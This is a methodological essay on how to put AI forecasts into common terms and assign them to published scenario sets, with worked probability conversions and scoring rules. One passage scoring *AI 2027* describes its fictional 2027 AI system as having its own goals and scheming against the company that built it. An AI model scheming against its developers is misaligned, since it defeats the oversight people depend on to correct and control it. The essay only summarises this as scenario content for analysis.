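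Analysts also need to check the units of task length. A two-hour task length that doubles every seven months from October 2025 reaches about 565 hours by mid-2030. That is 24 days of round-the-clock work, or about 70 eight-hour days. Seventy eight-hour days is more than three months of a person's working time, but the narrative describes tasks that take roughly a month. An analyst who matched forecasts to "24 days" without checking how many hours a day represents could place them in the wrong narrative.

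The nine specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, though all thought a wide range of scenarios was plausible. The paper assigns no probabilities and doesn't claim to cover every plausible future. It offers eight variants for uneven progress. In one, Forgetful AI, systems reason and create well but can't retain what they learn at work.

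The paper by Hobbs and colleagues contributed to the assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a notice that accompanies the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Bengio was also one of the nine specialists, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input. The paper and the safety report therefore don't provide independent support for the same four trajectories.

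The Centre for Future Generations wrote its five narratives, which run to about 2032, to stress-test policy. Its team narrowed 25 factors to nine and defined most of them with unusual precision. A "clear front-runner" is at least a year ahead of its competitors. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. Guardrails against misuse have failed if AI causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3 percent in an election. Readers can check these definitions far more easily than the UK axis that runs from a few dominant companies to "many".

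The team discarded AI uptake and job losses as "downstream" factors. It argued that the number of users depends heavily on what AI can do and how developers compete, and that job losses depend largely on how autonomously AI can work. These are reasonable guesses, but economists disagree about how strong those links are, so a set of narratives based on one answer can't be used to compare their forecasts.

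The team also revised its narratives after outside experts commented on them. For example, it had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. After reviewers described a long standoff instead, the team wrote both endings. The revised narratives are probably more realistic, but a mapper can no longer rely on each one matching a single combination of the nine assumptions.

### A crosswalk between the sets

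A crosswalk shows which narratives in one set correspond to which in another. The table below matches narratives across the three sets by the pace of capability progress.

| Pace to 2030 | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops near the level of 2025 | No match | Progress Stalls | No close match |
| Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress Slows | The Plateau |
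| Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Continues | Big AI; also Diplomacy and Arms Race until events interrupt them |
| Accelerates | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates | Take-off |

Most of these matches are easy to make because pace is a single scale and the UK and OECD sets draw on the same METR measurements. Both sets describe a world of slow progress in which AI resembles a competent assistant that needs well-defined tasks. In both, continued progress leads to systems that work from high-level instructions for the equivalent of a month.

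Scenario names are a less reliable basis for matching than descriptions. Despite its name, one version of The Plateau is closer to Slow Burn, where progress slows after 2028, than to Progress Stalls. In that version, developers complete a large training run in 2027, and progress stops only in 2028. Diplomacy fits different rows in different years because it starts fast and then slows after a major AI incident around the end of 2027.

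The three sets divide the future in much the same way, but this is also weaker evidence of a natural division than it looks, because their writers had been reading and advising one another. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, appears in the acknowledgements of both other sets. The Centre for Future Generations says the first UK set, which came out while its own work was under way, confirmed its choice of method.

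The matches between narratives don't hold for ownership, safety and cooperation. The OECD set doesn't score any of them, so its Progress Accelerates narrative fits both a world where one government controls the best AI and a world where a hundred companies sell it. The other two sets cover these subjects, but a narrative in one often matches different narratives in the other depending on the assumption.

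The UK's Take-Off, for example, matches the Centre's Take-off in pace but is closer to Arms Race in ownership, since the US government forms a partnership with its leading companies, China nationalises its AI sector, and the two countries compete as tensely as in the Cold War. In one version of the Centre's Take-off, developers are instead spread across many countries. Augmented Growth is also hard to match. Its pace suggests Big AI, but dangerous incidents lead its governments to cooperate on safety, which is more like Diplomacy.

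One problem is that the UK axes combine several things in one score. "Distribution and access" covers the number of leading companies, the price of AI, and the gap between open and closed models. A low score means a few dominant companies and high costs. Transformation Economy scores 1 and has two dominant companies, but AI is affordable for most uses. The Centre for Future Generations asks three yes-or-no questions on the same subject: whether there is a clear front-runner, whether the US lead over China is narrow, and whether powerful open-weight models exist. A reader can't answer all three from a UK score of 1.

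The security axis combines accidents and misuse. In Transformation Economy, which scores 4 on this axis, AI systems generally do what their operators want, but criminals and hostile states still seriously misuse them. Forecasts about AI escaping human control and about AI-assisted cyberattacks should therefore have different answers in this scenario. The Centre uses separate questions for guardrails against misuse and for whether developers can give very capable systems the goals they intend.

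Scenarios with equal scores can even describe different events. Take-Off and Transformation Economy both score 1 for global cooperation. The office defines that score as rivalry that leads to fragmentation and conflict, which fits Take-Off. But the text under Transformation Economy's score is mostly about countries such as the UK depending on foreign technology and losing leverage in trade negotiations. Someone forecasting the risk of war should not treat the two as equivalent.

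RAND published another set in 2025, with eight geopolitical futures. Assumptions about ownership and cooperation would be the natural way to link it to the sets above, but they are the hardest to match, so a crosswalk would have to compare the futures one by one.

A crosswalk is therefore safe to use for one assumption at a time. If a forecast depends only on how fast AI improves, an analyst can move it from Progress Continues to the middle of the UK set without much loss. If it also depends on who owns the technology, the analyst has to reread the forecast.

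### Few narratives or many

A set of three to five narratives leaves out most combinations of scores. The six UK axes, with five scores each, allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the UK set describes five of them. Abdelwahed and colleagues criticise the usual workshops for this. They add that experts favour familiar futures and that it is impractical to hold a new workshop whenever conditions change.

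Their alternative, the program Polyscene, enumerates narratives instead of choosing a handful. An analyst first describes the current situation as a list of facts, such as which countries are hostile to each other. The analyst then lists the events that could change those facts, the conditions each event requires, and rules that must hold throughout the story. In the paper's version of the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo can last only while the oil producers stay united, so the program rejects any story in which they split up and the embargo continues. Finally, the analyst sets a maximum number of events. The program returns one story for each distinct outcome it can reach and does not rank the stories by likelihood.

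Abdelwahed and colleagues tested this on wars among six countries, starting from data for January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With a budget of five events, the program returned eight narratives, which together put five of the 15 pairs at war. Those five pairs included all three wars that broke out among the six countries by January 2026. In a second test on shipping, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

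Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include three particular ones only about 2 percent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because some of the countries were already hostile in 2021. The researchers also wrote the paper after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included. A fairer test would fix the model now and compare its narratives with the events of the next five years.

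These tests did not apply Polyscene to AI, which would be a harder subject. The modeller would need rules for when companies let AI work unsupervised, or when automated research speeds up progress, and forecasters disagree about those rules. An economist and an AI researcher would write different models and get different lists of narratives, each complete under its own model's rules. The UK office makes such judgements when it rejects pairs and holds a vote. With Polyscene, the modeller makes them when writing the rules, which other people can at least see and change.

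A long list of narratives also makes forecasts hard to compare. If Cunningham's fourteen growth forecasts were spread over the 13 combinations that remained after the first UK exercise, each combination would have about one forecast on average, and hardly any forecasts would share a narrative. In a survey, every extra narrative adds a full set of questions for each respondent. Karger and colleagues used only three narratives.

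Enumeration is more useful for finding gaps before anyone settles on a short set. The analyst lists the combinations of the two or three assumptions that forecasters dispute most, and checks which have a narrative. For forecasts of AI's economic effects, those assumptions are the pace of progress and the speed of uptake. The UK narratives fill the grid like this:

| Pace of progress | Slow uptake | Quick uptake |
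|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Open Frontier, with medium adoption |
| Continues | Empty | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Accelerates | Empty | Take-Off |

An analyst could adopt the UK set for economic forecasts by writing two short narratives for the empty cells and choosing between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which share a cell. Adding a stall narrative that begins from present-day systems would bring the set to seven, plus a "none of these" category. This is about as many as a person sorting forecasts can keep apart, and a survey could use fewer. Ownership, safety and cooperation don't need separate narratives. The analyst can note them beside each forecast whose author states them and leave the space blank for the rest.

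## Putting forecasts into common terms before mapping them

Before matching a forecast to a narrative, an analyst has to work out what the forecast means. Forecasts from 2026 put something like AGI in 2027, 2032 or 2050. The forecasters are predicting different events and reporting different statistics, so part of the spread doesn't come from differences in what they believe. Filling in the same short record for every forecast helps separate that part from real disagreement. The last column of the table below shows what an analyst can do when two records differ.

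| Field | What to enter | When two forecasts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | The exact wording, with any success rate | Usually a limit at best, if one event implies the other |
| Stage | Whether a capability exists, people use it, or it changes society | No conversion |
| Place | A country, the world or a single company | Needs separate data on the other place |
| Horizon | The last date the forecast covers | Converts if the source gives probabilities for several dates |
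| Statistic | Mode, median or probability, and whose | Medians and probabilities convert with enough points, but a mode alone doesn't |
| Conditions | Everything the forecast takes as given | Converts if the source gives the odds of the condition and a forecast for when it fails |
| Date made | When the forecasters answered | No conversion |

If the source leaves something out, the analyst should write "not stated" rather than guess, because the next person to use the record would not be able to tell the guess from a fact.

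Checking the original question is useful because summaries often change the threshold. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues describe the same question as whether AI will solve one. A proof that a mathematician found with substantial help from AI would meet the original threshold but not the shortened one.

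Sarma and colleagues also give two definitions of "high-level machine intelligence". The first requires machines to outperform humans at every task, while the second, which is much easier to meet, requires them only to do most professions as well as a typical person. The 2047 date from the survey by Grace and colleagues refers to the first definition. Applying it to the second would make the respondents look far more sceptical than they are.

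### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues sort the events that AI forecasts predict into three stages. Capability existence is the first time a system can do something, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a large scale. Most forecasting methods try to predict capability existence, while economists usually forecast transformation.

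The delay between stages varies. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment. An analyst who turns "AGI by 2030" into "economic transformation by 2050" has assumed a twenty-year delay and so already chosen a slow-uptake narrative.

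A milestone's name often doesn't show its stage or how demanding it is. The table below compares several common milestones. Three come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and one comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the latest answers from the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Stage |
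|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Capability |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
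| High-level machine intelligence, as in the 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Capability |
| AGI, as the panel defines it | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Capability, with a limit on price |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Transformation |

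Some of these milestones imply others. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could almost certainly replace a company's programmers, so the probability of an Automated Coder by 2030 is roughly an upper limit on the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by then. In many other pairs, neither milestone implies the other. For example, Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires better performance than the panel's AGI, but only the panel's definition limits the price.

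Some forecasts fit none of the three stages. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several things people mean by AI "timelines", including the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before any measurable effect on the economy, so an analyst should record it as a separate event.

Even careful readers can put a forecast in the wrong stage. In the 2023 survey, for example, 69 years separate the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation of labour (2116). Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a forecast of very slow uptake. But *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, describes both results as dates when automation becomes feasible, which puts both in the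 capability stage.

One survey question is about tasks and the other is about occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, and someone with consistent beliefs would put the two dates close together. Much of the gap between the dates therefore seems to come from the wording, and it doesn't show how long deployment takes. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

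These dates also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

### Success rates

A threshold for AI agents needs to specify a success rate, because the length of task a model can complete depends on how often it must succeed. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. At 50 percent success, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a length of at least 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks.

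By May 2026, AI could already complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50 percent success rate. The panel's median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80 percent success rate on such tasks by 2030.

An analyst can roughly convert between the two success rates. The 50 percent horizon is at least 16 / 3.1, or about 5.2, times as long as the 80 percent horizon, a gap of about 2.4 doublings. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimates that METR's horizon doubles every four months. If both horizons grow at that pace, an 80 percent milestone comes at least nine months after the same milestone at 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon would also exceed eight hours by the end of 2026. The stricter threshold therefore explains only a small part of why the panel's date is as late as 2030, and most of the rest comes from the panel expecting slower progress.

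The record should also include which tasks the success rate applies to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He reports that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, forecasts of an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success refer to different thresholds depending on whether they are about benchmark tasks or office work.

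### Modes and medians

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and 15 percent in each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. Their mode is 2027, although they give AGI a 75 percent chance of arriving later. Their median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent.

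Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. A note added to it in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The same year could therefore be one author's median when writing began and the group's mode at publication.

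A model's output isn't always its author's forecast either. The *AI 2027* timelines model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes and missing factors in the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives both dates. An analyst can't convert a mode into a median without the rest of the distribution, or infer an author's personal forecast from a model's output without asking the author. AI Impacts recommends publishing two points on the distribution instead of a median alone. For its survey, it suggests a 20 percent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

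### From a conditional year to an unconditional one

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. The median expert gave it an 80 percent chance. For the year, assuming it happens, the median expert answered 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

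A heading in the institute's post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. A reader would take this to mean a 50 percent chance by 2050. But the 50 percent applies only if AGI arrives this century, which has an 80 percent chance. The unconditional probability by any year before 2100 is

P(AGI by that year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, if it arrives before 2100).

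This gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40 percent, by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065.

The unconditional median is the year when the product reaches 50 percent. The conditional probability must then be 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, which is halfway between the 50 percent point in 2050 and the 75 percent point in 2065. Linear interpolation gives about 2057, seven years later than the heading suggests.

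These figures are approximate because 80 percent and 2050 are each medians across many people, and the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. An example with three invented respondents shows how much this can matter.

| Respondent | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 81% |
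| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Carla | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40 percent, but the median of the three people's own probabilities is 16 percent. If Ben and Carla swapped their answers in the middle column, Ben would have the median answer to both questions and the median probability would be exactly 40 percent. The shortcut works well when the people who think AGI is likelier also expect it sooner. That pattern seems plausible for the real panel, but it can't be confirmed from the published medians.

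The experts disagree enough to make the shortcut inaccurate. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The accurate method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median, which requires the individual responses. This method would also handle anyone who gives AGI less than a 50 percent chance before 2100. Such a person has no unconditional median this century, even if their conditional median is 2040.

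### Three forecasts side by side

The table lists the converted panel forecast alongside forecasts from Metaculus and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project. The Metaculus date comes from the platform's list of AGI questions as of late July 2026.

| Field | Panel | Metaculus | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | "First general AI system", by the platform's criteria | Automated Coder |
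| Stage | Capability, with a limit on price | Capability | Capability |
| Place | Not stated | Not stated | Leading AI company |
| Horizon | To 2100 | Open-ended | To 2035 |
| Statistic | Median about 2057 | Median October 2032 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Conditions | None after conversion | None stated | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Date made | April to May 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |

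Converting the panel's forecast widens its gap with Metaculus from 18 years to 25. Part of the remaining gap comes from different capability thresholds. In July, the median for Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" was August 2028, four years earlier than the median for its "general" AI question. Metaculus's thresholds are generally low, but Sarma and colleagues note that some of its criteria include robotics, which the panel's definition leaves out. How much of the 25 years comes from thresholds and how much from different beliefs can't be determined from the published forecasts. That would require asking one group the other's question.

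Halstead's forecast has a condition that the others lack. To make it unconditional, an analyst would need the chance that governments or companies slow AI down, and the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 if they do. Halstead gives neither. His unconditional probability for January 2030 should still be no more than 60 percent, because the real world can't go faster than is technically feasible. If he thought there was a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that delayed the milestone past 2030, his unconditional probability would be 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 percent.

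A later forecast from the same group is easier to compare with the panel's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In a passage that Zvi quotes, it also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The panel's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI, as the panel defines it, by 2039.

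Fear of a slowdown would have to be very strong to explain this difference. To bring even the lowest figure, 35 percent, down to 20 percent, the forecaster would need to see a 43 percent chance of a slowdown that ruled out Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 (0.57 × 0.35 = 0.20). Even then, they would be giving it the same probability before 2028 that the panel gives for 2039, more than eleven years later.

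The dates of the forecasts may explain more of the difference. The panel answered in the spring, whereas Lifland and colleagues were responding to a new METR estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. They call METR's report their biggest single reason for changing their forecasts. Lifland's own median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The panel might have changed its forecasts too, but an analyst can't adjust its answers for evidence the panel hadn't seen.

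### Missing premises

The AI Futures Project's forecasts from April 2026 are harder to use than its later ones because it is unclear whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. That month, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Four months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explained that the group had never been clear on this point. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did allow for a slowdown, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some were assuming no slowdown.

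An analyst therefore can't tell whether Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is an unconditional median, like the one from Metaculus, or one that assumes AI development goes as fast as it can. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between his April and August forecasts. The group reported in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter, but an author who stopped allowing for a slowdown would also report an earlier date, even without new evidence about AI. The April record should say "not stated" under conditions, and the analyst should leave the dates as they are.

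The panel's 40 percent for 2050 combines the experts' expectations for futures with heavy investment and futures where investment collapses, so an analyst can't tell from it what the panel expects if investment collapses.

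## Assigning each forecast to a narrative

Once forecasts are in common terms, an analyst has to assign each one to a narrative. The biodiversity assessors did this by judgement and kept no record of how good each match was. The UK set allows a more careful method because the Government Office for Science scored its five narratives from 1 to 5 on six axes. An analyst can score a forecast on the same axes and measure how far it lies from each narrative.

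### Scoring a forecast

The analyst should start by writing down the narrative set, the year the scores refer to (2030 for the UK set), and the rule for turning scores into an assignment. Different rules can assign the same forecast to different narratives, so an analyst who has already seen the scores could choose a rule that gives the narrative they prefer.

A scorer then goes through the axes one at a time, looking for a passage that shows what the forecaster expects. The scorer copies the passage into the record, compares it with the office's description of the axis, and gives a score. If there is no such passage, the entry is again "not stated". The scorer does not fill the gap with what similar forecasters usually think. For example, someone who expects AGI by 2030 may well expect an arms race too, but if the scorer enters a low cooperation score for that reason, the two views will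 appear together in the finished mapping only because the scorer assumed they do.

A source can also discuss a subject without making a forecast about it. For example, an author can write ten pages on how to prevent an arms race without predicting one. The entry is still "not stated", with a note that the source covers the subject.

The office describes only the two ends of each axis on the UK scale, so a scorer has to work out the middle scores from the narratives. Some scores have no example, such as 2 and 4 for capability and 3 for security. Two careful readers can easily differ by a point. The office's descriptions of its charts also don't always match the scores in its headings. Slow Burn, for example, has a 4 for security in the heading and about 5 on the chart. The calculations below use the scores in the headings.

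Two people should score every forecast separately and compare notes only when both have finished. Preferably, they should disagree about AI, because readers tend to look for whatever matters in their own view. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a reply to an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain that the points he treats as decisive are not the ones they do. Alexander was surprised that they had hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own design. They had left it out because they don't think it would remove the obstacles to building and using powerful AI. A scorer who shared Alexander's view might have searched at length for their position on it and missed the passages about adoption.

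After comparing notes, the two scorers can agree on a final score, but the record should keep the original ones.

### Four rules and one awkward forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to keep improving at its present pace until 2030, but expects firms' slow reorganisation and worries about liability to hold back its use. The forecast scores 3 for capability, 3 for distribution, 4 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for labour displacement and 3 for cooperation. The table shows how many points separate it from each UK narrative.

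| Narrative | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Transformation Economy | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

The simplest rule assigns a forecast to the narrative with the smallest total, which here is Slow Burn by a wide margin. But in Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, and the forecaster has said that it will not slow.

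Small changes to the scoring don't correct the result. Squaring the differences, so that one large gap counts for more than several small ones, still puts the forecast closer to Slow Burn (4) than to Augmented Growth (15). Giving capability extra weight changes the result only if it counts for more than three and a half times as much as each other axis. The forecast agrees with Slow Burn on the other five axes, and two of those, adoption and labour displacement, partly overlap because a forecast of slow uptake will usually score low on both.

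People make the same mistake without any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently from readers whom the model had disappointed. They found this strange, because they had argued that AI's effects "will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". GPT-5's performance, weak or strong, was not evidence for or against that claim. In a mapping, the mistake would also distort the totals. An analyst who applied the nearest-profile rule to twenty economists who expect rapid progress and slow uptake would count all twenty as expecting progress to slow.

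A second rule requires the forecast to match the narrative's defining assumption before the other axes count. The Government Office for Science groups its narratives by the pace of capability progress, so capability is the obvious choice. Matching on capability rules out Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Take-Off, and of the remaining two, Augmented Growth is closer. Augmented Growth fits the forecast on capability, but it includes an economic boom driven by the widespread adoption that the forecaster doubts.

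The rule works if a forecast must match a narrative on both capability and adoption, for example to within one point. No narrative then matches the invented forecast, so it goes into "none of these". The office acknowledges that capable AI could coexist with low adoption, and adds that fewer people might then lose their jobs. That future is almost the same as the invented forecast, and it belongs in one of the two empty cells in the grid of pace and uptake.

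The third rule, partial membership, lets a forecast belong to several narratives at once. One way to calculate the shares is to divide 1 by each distance and scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

share of narrative *i* = (1 / *dᵢ*) / (sum of 1 / *d* over all five narratives).

This makes the forecast 56 percent Slow Burn, 16 percent Augmented Growth, 10 percent each Open Frontier and Transformation Economy, and 7 or 8 percent Take-Off. The formula is arbitrary. Dividing by the square of the distance is just as reasonable and raises Slow Burn's share to 86 percent. The shares also have to add up to 100 percent even when a forecast fits none of the narratives. A reader could easily mistake them for probabilities and wrongly conclude that the forecaster sees a 7 percent chance of Take-Off.

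Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to distrust mixtures. Many people have looked for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining parts of each can be inconsistent, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They do consider it coherent to accept either their arguments about the economy or their arguments about safety and reject the other set, because the two sets barely overlap. A useful record of partial membership would therefore list the axes on which a forecast matches each narrative. For example, "Slow Burn on everything except capability, where it matches Augmented Growth" is much more informative than "56 percent Slow Burn".

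Under the fourth rule, the scorer spreads probabilities over the narratives and "none of these". A scorer may do this for two different reasons, and the record has to specify which one applies. The first is that the scorer is unsure what the forecaster meant. For the invented forecast, a scorer might put 85 percent on "none of these", 10 percent on Augmented Growth in case they have misread the passages on adoption, and 5 percent on Slow Burn in case they have misread those on capability.

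The second reason is that the forecaster is unsure what will happen. Suppose another forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that progress slows and a 60 percent chance that it continues, and expects slow uptake either way. Then 40 percent belongs to Slow Burn and 60 percent to "none of these", and assigning the forecast to only one of them would discard the rest. Because the UK narratives overlap, the scorer first has to make them mutually exclusive, for example by considering only what the world looks like at the end of 2030.

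Forecasts about the economy are best assigned by requiring a match on capability and adoption, and using the total distance only to choose between narratives that pass. However, a one-point difference in a score can change the result. If the second scorer gave the invented forecast a 2 for capability, the forecast would pass as Slow Burn at a distance of 1. The analyst should apply the rule to each scorer's numbers separately and flag any forecast whose narrative differs between scorers. Probabilities are worth adding when the forecaster has supplied them.

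### Scoring three real sources

Real sources fit the narratives less neatly, mostly because they leave so much out. The table gives one reasonable set of scores for *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which is an example of an institutional assessment from 2026.

| Axis | *AI 2027*, as of September 2027 | *AI as Normal Technology* | Sarma and colleagues |
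|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | Not stated, but below 5 | 3, as an assumption |
| Distribution | 2 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Security | 1 | 4 | Not stated |
| Adoption | 3 | 1 | Not stated |
| Labour displacement | 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Global cooperation | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |

*AI 2027* is the easiest to score because it is the most specific. By September 2027, each copy of the leading system is better at AI research than any human, and by the end of the year AI outperforms people at every task, so capability gets a 5. Security gets a 1 because the September system has goals of its own and is willing to scheme against the company that built it, and because China has stolen the weights of an earlier model. Cooperation also gets a 1. The US attacks Chinese computers in retaliation for the theft, both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, and China seeks an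 arms control treaty without success.

The other three scores are more debatable. For distribution, 2 is a better score than 1 because, although the leading company keeps its best model to itself, it sells the public a cheap version that outperforms the company's typical employee, and its rivals are only months behind. A 3 seems right for both adoption and labour displacement. The cheap model is hugely useful for remote work, but many of the start-ups selling AI to white-collar professions are still only promising to transform them. Companies have almost stopped hiring programmers, but consultants who help businesses install AI have never had better prospects.

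With these scores, *AI 2027* is 3 points from Take-Off and 9 from the next closest narratives, Open Frontier and Transformation Economy. The required-match rule also assigns it to Take-Off, and setting the distribution score to 1 doesn't change the result.

The match is weak evidence that forecasts naturally fall into this type, because the two texts may not be independent. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and the British narrative uses the same phrase about a small lead. In both, AI companies pay people to record themselves doing tasks that AI still finds hard. The British writers may have borrowed from *AI 2027*, or both texts may have drawn on the same discussions.

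The UK scores describe 2030, but *AI 2027* has two endings, and the race slows down in one of them. Anyone scoring it for 2030 has to choose an ending first, and that choice could change the scores for security and cooperation.

The story should also be scored separately from its writers' own forecasts. It belongs in Take-Off, but Lifland's forecast should be spread over several narratives. The writers described the pace of progress during 2027 as roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the improvements that fill 2027 would take until the end of 2031, and the world of 2030 would still be some way short of Take-Off. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when they published the story. Take-Off requires AI to outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, which is much harder, so he presumably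 gave it less than a 50 percent chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are much harder to place. Their clearest score is a 1 for adoption, because they expect transformative effects to take decades. In slides of the same title, Narayanan traces the path from invention through products and early users to wider social adaptation, and stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. On the UK scale, a 1 still means that people and businesses use AI regularly. Security gets a tentative 4, because they argue in their guide that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. A stricter scorer would enter "not stated", because control can be feasible without anyone achieving it.

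They give no capability forecast for 2030, saying only that their argument holds even if progress is rapid. Their views rule out a score of 5, because they reject a fast take-off and think there are few real tasks on which AI could far outperform trained people, but any lower score is possible. On jobs, they place themselves at the more aggressive end of the range among economists but give no date. The essay discusses arms races as a risk but doesn't predict how governments will behave. The guide covers how AI reaches its users and doesn't forecast how many companies will lead.

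With only two scores to compare, the nearest-profile rule matches *AI as Normal Technology* perfectly to Slow Burn, at a distance of 0 points, and puts it at least 4 points from every other narrative. The distance is 0 only because the essay has no score on the axis where it might disagree with Slow Burn. The entry should therefore record that the essay fits both Slow Burn and the missing narrative of capable AI with slow uptake. An analyst can avoid such false matches by not assigning a forecast to a single narrative whenever a defining axis is "not stated".

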